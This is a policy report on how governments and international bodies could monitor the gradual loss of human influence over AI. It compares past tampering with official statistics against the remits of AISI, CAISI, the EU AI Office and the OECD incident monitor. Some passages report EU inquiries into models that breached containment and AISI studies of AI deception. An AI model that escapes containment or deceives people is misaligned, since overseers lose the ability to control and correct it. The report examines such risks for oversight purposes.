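| Published methods | Helped outsiders look for tampering | Let Cavallo rebuild the index | EU accounting rules let Eurostat check the deficit |
| Outside replication | Observers have found no manipulation | Exposed the false index | Difficult without the government's own accounts |
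| International review | Played little part | The IMF's censure came six years after the takeover | Eurostat defended the figures but could not stop the courts |

The administration dismissed McEntarfer less than halfway through a four-year term, which the president could end at will. The figures seem to have been better protected than she was, because career staff at the BLS compile them. Matsumoto told senators that he would be the bureau's only political appointee and that career staff would approve any change of method, with notice to the public beforehand. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the administration plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Groshen fears that statisticians will be among them. The administration had also disbanded the outside advisory boards on economic data before it dismissed McEntarfer.

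International review depends on the country's cooperation. By January 2013, Argentina's regular IMF consultation was 62 months overdue (IMF, 2013), and the IMF's board had to rely on informal briefings. Eurostat had stronger powers over Greece because EU law lets it inspect the accounts behind a deficit figure. Its support probably helped to keep Greece's figure in place, but it had no say over the criminal charges.

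### Does interference defeat itself?

These cases could seem reassuring, because each became public and governments that tamper with statistics risk losing the trust of voters and lenders. If tampering is likely to be detected and the consequences are serious, most governments can be expected to leave their statisticians alone.

Argentina supports the first half of this argument. By October 2007 provincial statistics offices were putting inflation closer to 15%, while INDEC's index had risen 5% in eight months, according to MercoPress' *Inflationary debate rages in Argentina* (2007). But the falsification continued for years after it was exposed. It also saved the government money, because around 42% of its debt was indexed and each extra percentage point of inflation added over $400 million to the cost of servicing it, as GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week*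 reported. Cavallo thinks these savings were negligible beside the damage to the economy. He suspects that the government meant to hide what it took for a temporary rise and then found the lie increasingly hard to admit. Daniel and Lanata Briones (2019), in *Battles over numbers*, argue that the loss of confidence in the index seriously undermined the government's ability to control inflation. But such damage will not deter a government that expects to need false figures for only a few months.

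In the United States, the dismissal was public from the start, and Antoni's failed nomination suggests that it was politically damaging. Scrutiny may have helped to keep the data honest, but it did much less to stop the loss of staff and of price data. That loss has several causes and partly predates the dismissal.

Greece fits the argument worst. Eurostat doubted Greek figures for years before the government corrected them, and the correction helped to set off a debt crisis, so the misreporting was detected and did great financial damage. The later prosecution of Georgiou was also public, but he suffered most of the harm from it himself. The evidence is also biased, because successful interference would not appear on any list of known cases.

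### Why human influence would be harder to protect

Argentines could compare the official inflation rate with their shopping bills, but people have no similar way to check how often officials overrule the software that decides benefit claims. If a ministry reported that staff had reviewed every refusal, a rejected claimant would know only about their own case. The ministry under examination would hold all the records.

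A government could weaken a measure of human influence and give a plausible technical excuse. Suppose a survey asks whether a person reviews each automated decision, and a new version counts a case as reviewed if an official had the option to open the file. The reported rate of human review could rise from 30% to 95% with no change in how anyone works. Decades of agreed conventions would make a similar trick with a price index easy to detect. Measures of human influence have no such conventions yet, so an official might have a reasonable case for the new wording. A monitor could partly protect itself by publishing its definitions before it collects any data.

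The measure would also have fewer defenders than inflation figures have. Argentine unions used independent inflation estimates in pay negotiations, and investors in indexed bonds lost money when the official rate was too low. Nobody's wages or bonds depend on the share of decisions that people can reverse. A government could probably cancel such a series with little political opposition, at least in the series' first years.

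Outsiders could replicate part of it. A university or consumer group could recruit people with real claims, ask them to contest automated decisions, and record how many reached someone with the authority to change the result. Like Cavallo, researchers could first try their method on agencies whose records they trusted. This would cover public services reasonably well, but not the security services or the advice that AI systems give to ministers. Researchers would also need legal protection, given what happened to the economists in Argentina, and it would help if some worked abroad and kept copies of the data there.

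The monitor's staff would need legal protections as well as a fixed term. Its founding law could let the head publish without approval from a minister or a board, and could protect staff from personal liability for figures they had produced by the published methods. Georgiou's conviction depended on who had to approve a release. The monitor would also need secure funding over several years, because a government can leave every legal protection in place and still leave it with too few people to do the work.

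## Should AI safety institutes watch society as well as models?

Staff at AI safety institutes often test models before companies release them, and they know the technology far better than most statisticians. But they work inside governments and have few legal protections. The British institute has already begun to study how people use AI, while the American one concentrates on national security and on helping US companies compete.

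### The UK institute's work on society

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI began a programme on "societal resilience" that same year, although its new name suggested a focus on threats such as cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the programme tracks how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI through data collection, interviews and field observation. It focuses on the sectors that matter most to people's lives, especially where people encounter AI in ways they cannot necessarily control or consent to.

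The Societal Resilience team sends risk assessments to the government. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* sets out its four priorities:

- **Critical overreliance:** dependence on AI for decisions about energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications, which could lead to accidents or widespread failures.
- **Emotional dependence:** unhealthy attachment to AI companions and other humanlike systems, particularly among young and vulnerable people.
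- **Fraud and crime:** more convincing scams, carried out faster and on a larger scale.
- **Financial instability:** AI agents whose connected decisions could make markets more volatile or cause a crash.

AISI chose risks that could cause serious harm in the near term and that it thought it could track and reduce. It also wants to monitor AI's effects on the labour market and public information, and the use of AI in education, healthcare and justice.

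Overreliance comes closest to gradual disempowerment, but AISI describes the danger as one of breakdown, which a slow loss of influence need not involve.

AISI also has a programme called Human Influence, but it studies how AI systems could manipulate, persuade or deceive people, rather than how people influence AI systems. It relies mostly on laboratory experiments. In one, people and an AI chatbot play a game in which a detective questions another player by text to work out their gender, and that player has been told either to tell the truth or to lie. The results should show how well the chatbot can deceive people and read their intentions. They would help with the tests of AI persuasion that Kulveit and colleagues propose, but they would not show whether a tenant can overturn a refusal by a letting agent's software.

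AISI's Societal Impacts team was also recruiting in mid-2026. Its job notice, *Research Engineer*, lists the team's subjects as crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering (tricking people into giving away secrets or access). One suggested project was to collect and analyse AI agents that developers had made public.

### Counting the tools that AI agents use

AISI has already published a study of this kind. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools for AI agents, published between November 2024 and February 2026. An AI agent is a model that can act through other software, and its tools determine which actions it can take.

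The tools all use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A developer who wants agents to use a calendar, for example, publishes a small program called a server, which contains tools for tasks such as reading and adding events. Stein searched GitHub, a code-sharing website, for servers that at least one user had starred, added others from a registry called Smithery, and checked the collection against two well-known lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. He then removed duplicates, servers without stars, and entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388.

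An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three types, using categories from the US institute.

| Type | What the tool lets an agent do | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Find and read data | Search for tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyse data or ideas | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Change something outside the agent | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

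To check Claude's sorting, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each classified a sample of 100 without seeing its answers. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time. They agreed less often, 72% of the time, on whether a server had a narrow purpose, such as sending one cryptocurrency, or a general one, such as operating a web browser.

Stein could find download figures for 3,854 of the servers, which held 42,498 tools. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

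The method may exaggerate this trend, because it counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, each download adds nine uses of action tools to the total, even if the agent only reads files. A few popular servers with many action tools could change the figure a lot.

### How the study rated the stakes

Stein rated the stakes of a tool by the occupation it would help with. Claude matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET also gives each occupation a score out of 100, based on surveys of workers about how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein treated scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

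Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. The main exception was finance, where unusually many action tools supported high-stakes occupations. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

An occupation's score can be a poor guide to what a particular tool does. Stein found that medical tools could process images but not authorise prescriptions, although both tasks belong to a high-stakes profession. Matching tools to specific tasks was also less reliable than sorting them into broad fields of work.

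### What public repositories miss

Companies often build private connections between agents and their own systems, and these never appear on GitHub. Download counts also leave out tools that run on remote servers and many of the connectors built into chatbots. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. About 90% of downloads were of servers for software and IT work, so the study provides little evidence about the insurers, landlords and benefits offices whose decisions affect the public.

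The trend towards general-purpose tools will make the gaps larger. A payment tool has an obvious use, but an agent with a browser could be reading the news or filing a tax return. The method would stop working if agents made their own tools as they needed them. This is plausible, since the share of new servers with signs of AI help in their code rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

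For a monitor of human influence, the biggest omission is how much control people keep over agents. Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how its user configures it. The same email tool can require approval for every message or send a thousand without approval. He cites a survey in which 68% of organisations using agents allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened. The rise in action tools is therefore compatible with close supervision, and Stein calls the wider structural risks of agents mostly theoretical so far.

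AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* may be more useful as an early warning. A volunteer's tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one and eight months before OpenAI did. The study was also part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, so it had an outside user from the start. A monitor could use the study's payment figures to decide which banks to question about who approves an agent's transactions.

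### The US institute and "demonstrable risks"

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs CAISI's evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI is also the AI industry's main contact in the federal government, and part of its job is to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

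CAISI is part of NIST, the national standards laboratory. Leading companies take part in CAISI's testing voluntarily, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. NIST (2026) reported that by March 2026 CAISI had agreements giving it privileged access to three leading AI developers' models before and after release.

CAISI does study AI in use, but mainly to help it spread. It plans to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks, and NIST was holding discussions on what stops hospitals, schools and financial firms from adopting it. If a lender used less AI because a loan officer had to review every refusal, an adoption study might list the review as a barrier, while a monitor of human influence would record it as a safeguard.

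CAISI could still collect relevant evidence at little extra cost by including some deliberately wrong AI answers in its productivity studies.

### Would the 2026 bills change this?

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared three days earlier, would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and have it measure the risks of AI systems, including risks to national and economic security. The text does not define economic security, so a director might be able to include an industry's dependence on AI among those risks.

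The draft is weaker on the other tests. Evaluations would be voluntary for companies. The centre could not publish what they shared without their consent, and no government could use that information to regulate them. The director would have no fixed term and could choose whether to publish evaluations. The centre would receive up to $20 million a year, and the law would expire after five years. An annual report would go to two congressional committees, but nobody would have to respond to it.

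*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte thought Congress might combine them for a vote in December. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and undergo independent checks, but it addresses catastrophic risk.

In November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass their AI legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. It gave the centre's proposed budget as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, five times the figure in the June draft. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the new majority's plans for AI as unclear.

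### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other named members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). No named member comes from the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI.

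The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its charter also includes a review of how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. Better incident reporting would be valuable, but a gradual loss of human influence may never produce an incident. The force answers to the president and his chief of staff, so it would be badly placed to criticise the White House's own use of AI.

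A few days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. If the Census Bureau followed the order in its questionnaires, the new term could break the series on AI use a second time.

### What the international network covers

The UK and US institutes also belong to an international network of similar bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The name suggests a group focused on testing models. According to AISI, members worked together in a July 2025 exercise on methods for testing AI agents, including tests of whether they leak sensitive information or assist fraud.

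The network's published work covers how to evaluate AI systems, but not how societies change as they adopt them. The network could still help a monitor by agreeing on a standard test of whether human reviewers notice an AI system's mistakes. Countries could then compare results, which they cannot do while each institute designs its own experiment.

### The case for a wider remit

AISI makes the main argument for studying society. In *Navigating the uncharted*, it argues that governments can take on questions that might otherwise go unstudied, and that AISI can combine technical expertise with knowledge from inside government. Stein, who works at AISI, argues that monitoring tools would let regulators examine what agents can do as well as what models write. AISI and Stein both have a stake in the answer, since a wider remit would probably bring AISI more money and staff.

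AISI's technical staff are the strongest argument for giving it this role. It has more than 100 of them and a budget of £66 million a year. People who know how models fail can design realistic mistakes to test whether a benefits officer is paying attention, and AISI already runs experiments on people. It also has over £15 million for research grants, some of which could pay consumer groups to find out what happens when people contest automated decisions.

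Early access to models can show AISI which decisions organisations may soon be able to hand over to AI. To learn about the decisions they have already handed over, AISI would need records from the organisations themselves, such as a bank's appeal records, which its access to models gives it no right to see.

AISI's ties to government give its findings a direct route to people with power. The Bank of England can act on evidence about payments in a way that a university cannot. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

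### The case against

Lutnick is the most prominent defender of a narrow remit. When he announced CAISI, he argued that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His concern is partly justified here, because a testing body that published disputed figures on human influence could lose credibility on cyberattacks, where its evidence is stronger. However, if it studied only risks that can already be demonstrated, it would not take the measurements needed to detect a risk that develops slowly.

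A more serious objection is that AISI is not independent. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government wants AI to transform public services. If AISI reported that citizens were losing the ability to challenge those services, it would be criticising the government's own policy. Leung, for example, could be advising the prime minister on AI while helping to run a body that assessed how much ministers relied on it.

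Access to models also depends on developers' goodwill. AISI describes itself as an independent technical partner to AI companies, and it lacks the EU AI Office's legal powers to demand information. If it reported that a company's product left customers unable to overrule their own software, the company might take longer to share its next model. The public would then learn less about both model risks and the loss of human influence. CAISI faces the same risk.

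A wider remit could also draw people away from work that few others can do. Testing an unreleased model for help with biological weapons requires secrecy, security clearances and the developer's cooperation. A university could repeat Stein's count of public agent tools without any of these.

Finally, ministers can change what the institutes look at. Lutnick redirected the American institute without waiting for Congress, and the White House, in its 2025 AI plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. No British law would prevent a similar change at AISI. Even a government that supports societal work could let it lapse after a serious cyberattack, when every technical expert would seem to be needed elsewhere.

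These objections are strongest against having an institute judge whether people are losing influence. They matter less if it only develops tests and supplies data. AISI could publish the code and definitions behind its count of agent tools, and any tests it designs for human reviewers, so that a statistical office or university could continue the series if a minister ended the programme.

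## What can the EU AI Office and its scientific panel find out and require?

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office has the legal power to demand information from the companies that make AI models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises it and can send it formal alerts about models. But people may lose influence mainly because of what banks, employers and public offices do with AI, and the AI Office has little authority over most of them.

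### Which companies the AI Office supervises

The Commission and the member states share enforcement, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that bring models capable of many kinds of task to market. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, it also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model and AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee other AI systems.

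Suppose a software firm builds a credit-checking system on another company's model and sells it to a bank. The AI Office can question the company that made the model, but a national authority supervises the credit-checking system.

Providers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines this as a risk that:

- is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models;
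- has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole"; and
- can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's maker through the firms that build on it to their customers.

Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the model's size and number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic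 risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

### From a question to a fine

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to hand over the documentation it must keep under the Act and any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

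If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation, and can ask for access to the model's source code.

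Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A provider may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the case.

A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores any of these requests risks a fine. *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

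The power to request information is the most valuable of these for monitoring human influence. Model providers may hold records of how often customers let AI agents act without approval, as Anthropic did for its coding agent. But an ordinary request under Article 91 must help the Commission judge whether a provider is complying, so the AI Office could not use one only to compile statistics about society. Where a provider must assess systemic risks, the Office could ask how it assessed the danger that customers would become unable to overrule its agents, and what usage data it examined.

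### How the panel votes

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's 60 members serve renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three members, and at least four-fifths must be nationals of European Economic Area countries (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The Commission says most members work in universities. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a lead author of the International AI Safety Report, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

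The Commission says the panel members' expertise includes model testing, risk assessment methods, cybersecurity, misuse and "emergent systemic risks". It does not list public administration or labour markets, although its announcement mentions experience with AI's societal impact. The panel seems well equipped to assess what a model can do, but it is less clear that it could judge whether a welfare office still has staff who can overturn the model's decisions.

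The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert. Under Article 90, it can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The alert must include the facts, the reasons for suspicion, and a contact at the company concerned.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all panel members for an alert, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. Once the AI Office has all the information it requires, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. An alert therefore forces a decision, but it is weaker than a comply-or-explain rule because the regulation does not oblige the Office to give reasons for closing it.

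The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. A rapporteur, a member responsible for a particular task, must make the request, and at least a third of the members (20 of the 60) must authorise it. The AI Office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. If it refuses, it must tell the panel why. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives.

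This route may be broader than an ordinary request, because the information only has to be necessary for one of the panel's tasks. These tasks include warning of possible systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. The panel could therefore ask several large providers the same question about unsupervised use, even if none of them appeared to have broken the law.

Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see what a provider sends back. If the panel later voted on an alert, the other 57 members would have to rely on their three colleagues' account of the evidence.

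### The first requests

According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent out two sets of requests on 29 August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers. One set concerned security, independent evaluations of models, and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of this set, but Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

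The questions about monitoring after release are the most relevant to human influence. The answers could show what providers know about how their customers use AI, and so what the panel could sensibly ask for later.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices.

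Within six months of its appointment, the panel had therefore influenced what the AI Office asked two leading companies. But a breach of containment is a distinct event that a company can date and describe. A provider could fully answer these questions without revealing whether its customers still check the work they delegate.

The panel came closer to that subject on 23 November, when it met in person for the first time. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". Socio-technical risks arise from how people and technology interact, so they could include the risk that officials stop questioning a system's advice. The AI Office also invited members to propose their own topics.

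Neither the Commission's account of that meeting nor its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions a qualified alert. The panel could conceivably have issued one privately. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal confidential information, but it does not specify whether an alert counts as either.

### Could a slow loss of influence justify an alert?

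Parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk fit gradual disempowerment well. Harm to "the society as a whole" counts, and it need only be reasonably foreseeable. The definition also covers harm that spreads along the value chain, such as through thousands of firms using the same model. The panel can issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" a risk, so it would not have to wait until people had already lost influence.

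The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models, is harder to satisfy. A bank can use a simple scoring program to refuse loans and leave applicants with nobody to appeal to. Such cases fall outside the definition, however many people they affect.

The first ground for an alert is also difficult to meet, because it requires a concrete, identifiable risk from a particular model. If 5,000 offices across the EU used models from several companies, and most of them gradually stopped employing people who can overturn a decision, the cause would be mainly the offices' staffing decisions, which no model provider controls. The Commission could order one company to withdraw its model, but the offices using it would probably switch to a competitor's, and the reviewers would still be gone.

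An alert is more plausible when the evidence points to one model. The cases below are hypothetical, and lawyers could reasonably dispute each assessment.

| Situation | Case for an alert |
|---|---|
| In tests, human reviewers miss far more errors from one advanced model than from its rivals | Strong, because the risk comes from an identifiable model and researchers can measure it |
| One advanced model prepares benefit decisions in 15 countries, and none of them could return to manual processing within a year | Plausible, because so many governments depend on the same model |
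| A model below the computing threshold has tens of millions of users | Plausible on the second ground, because the Commission can take the number of users into account when it designates a model |
| Thousands of offices use different models and remove their human reviewers | Weak, because no single model causes the loss |

An alert on the second ground does not require a concrete risk, but it achieves less. If it succeeded, the provider would take on the extra duties that come with systemic risk, including assessing the risks of its own model. Providers of the most advanced models already have those duties, so the alert would add nothing for those models.

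The panel could also try to address a general trend by issuing alerts about several models at once. Article 90 does not rule this out, but the panel would still need evidence about each model and a majority for each alert.

Even a successful alert would lead only to measures against providers. The Commission might require a provider to make its AI agent wait for approval by default, or to give customers records of how often staff reject the agent's proposals. These changes would help a benefits office that wanted to keep control, but they would not oblige any benefits office to employ someone with the time and authority to hear an appeal.

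Other parts of the Act could produce evidence about the offices themselves. Certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and in late 2026 the European Commission was collecting comments on a draft questionnaire to help them. If the questionnaire covered who could reverse a decision and how often they did so, national authorities might learn more about human influence from the answers than the AI Office could from a model's source code. The Commission also accepts complaints from firms that build on other companies' models, according to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Such a firm could report a provider for withholding information the firm needed to supervise the model, but a person refused a loan by the firm's system could not use this channel.

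The panel can also gather evidence through public hearings. If at least three members ask for one, the chair may have the panel's secretariat organise it, and the European Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions. A hearing held to prepare an alert could bring together benefits officials, trade unions and consumer groups, whom the AI Office cannot compel to answer information requests about models. It might put useful evidence on record even if the panel decided that no single model was to blame.

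### How far the panel depends on the Commission

The rules protect the panel well from AI companies. Members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publicly declare their interests. The Act also forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone, including the Commission.

The Commission nevertheless controls much of what the panel needs to work. It selects the members, decides whether to renew their terms, and can dismiss those who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. It formally appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

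The rules on pay and appointments may matter more in practice. The Commission pays panel members for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Only a rapporteur can submit a request for information from a company, so the panel cannot make one until the Commission or the secretariat appoints a rapporteur.

These rules would matter most if the panel took up a subject that the Commission preferred to avoid. Human influence could be such a subject, because one purpose of the AI Act, as Marcelin notes, is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. A finding that AI was weakening people's influence over public services would therefore be awkward for the Commission. The AI Office could avoid such a finding, without having to suppress one, by assigning the panel other work or refusing a request for data as disproportionate.

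Members have some protection because most have university posts and don't rely on the panel for their living, and the Commission would find it hard to remove many of them without attracting attention. They could also criticise the AI Office's priorities in general terms, but the duty of confidentiality would prevent them from publishing a company's data to show that the AI Office had been wrong to close an alert. The panel is also less free to obtain evidence than to give opinions.

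The AI Office's remit also leaves out most government use of AI. The Office can ask a provider about the model a ministry uses, but its powers over providers do not let it ask the ministry how often officials overrule that model. EU law also gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest online platforms, but this would not fill the gap.

### The advisers' statement on dependency

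A week before the panel's November meeting, two other groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, dated 16 November 2026, observes that individuals, organisations and whole societies are coming to depend on AI as it becomes embedded in government, business and essential services. It argues that traditional safeguards are no longer enough.

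The advisers recommend letting lower-risk uses advance more quickly, while requiring stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. This addresses gradual disempowerment more directly than the grounds for an alert do, because it covers how organisations deploy AI as well as what models can do. A benefits office that dismissed its last experienced caseworkers would find that difficult to reverse, whichever model it used. Before the dismissals, a regulator could, for example, require the office to show that it could still process claims manually.

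They also call for continuous monitoring, independent evaluations, and reporting of incidents and near misses, partly to protect democratic accountability and human agency. Of these, continuous monitoring matters most for detecting a slow decline. The AI Office does not have to follow the advice, but it had invited panel members to suggest topics, and a member who wanted to study dependence on AI could cite the statement.

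The advisers are worried partly about strategic dependence. They want Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty and to be able to evaluate and govern AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. If a European company replaced an American one as the supplier of a benefits system, Europe would depend less on foreign technology, but claimants would find it no easier to challenge a decision. A monitor would need to record dependence on foreign suppliers separately from dependence on the AI system itself.

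## What do the OECD's AI observatory and incident monitor record?

The EU AI Office can force model companies that fall under EU law to answer its questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reaches more countries but cannot force anyone to answer. Its AI Policy Observatory, launched in 2020, collects what governments, companies and journalists choose to disclose about AI. The observatory's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor logs harm from AI that the press has reported.

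### Who governs the observatory and pays for it

Since July 2024 the OECD has run its AI work jointly with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that promotes responsible AI. According to the OECD, the partnership reached 46 members when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Its members include India and Brazil as well as the OECD's own members, but not China.

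Members can approve work before the OECD publishes it, as GPAI did with the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents. This makes governments more likely to use a definition, but it could let them soften a report on their own use of AI.

The OECD is funded by members' dues and by voluntary contributions to particular projects, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Germany leads and supports the programme on AI, work and skills, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supports the incident monitor. A donor can stop funding a project without any government leaving the OECD, so a long-running data series on human influence would be safer if it were funded by members' dues.

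The observatory's policy database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), and national officials can add entries themselves. The observatory also publishes investment figures, including those in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The OECD's data on firms' use of AI come from national surveys and have the same gaps. A policy entry can show that a country requires human review of automated benefit decisions, but not whether the reviewers ever change those decisions.

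### From news article to incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human or legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, it is an incident when software wrongly stops a disabled person's benefits, and a hazard when a test shows that the software would do so.

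The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor finds them:

1. Event Registry, a news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards events that seem unrelated to harm. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
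3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If the models first called an event an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
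5. Software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them should be merged with it.

By late October 2026, the monitor held about 18,579 incidents and hazards. The OECD gives two different averages for daily additions, about 10 and about 30.

The monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event. The method changed in November 2024, when AI language models replaced older machine-learning techniques. The OECD is reclassifying the earlier entries, and until it finishes, comparisons across that date are unreliable. If OpenAI withdrew one of the models, the OECD would have to replace it, and new entries might again not be comparable with older ones.

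### What the counts can bear

In October 2026 AI systems found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and many sites went offline for repairs. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* recorded this as three entries over two days. It classed two as incidents and the third as a hazard, because supposedly no harm had occurred yet. The monitor also lists Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres as an AI incident, although the AI systems suffered the harm rather than caused it.

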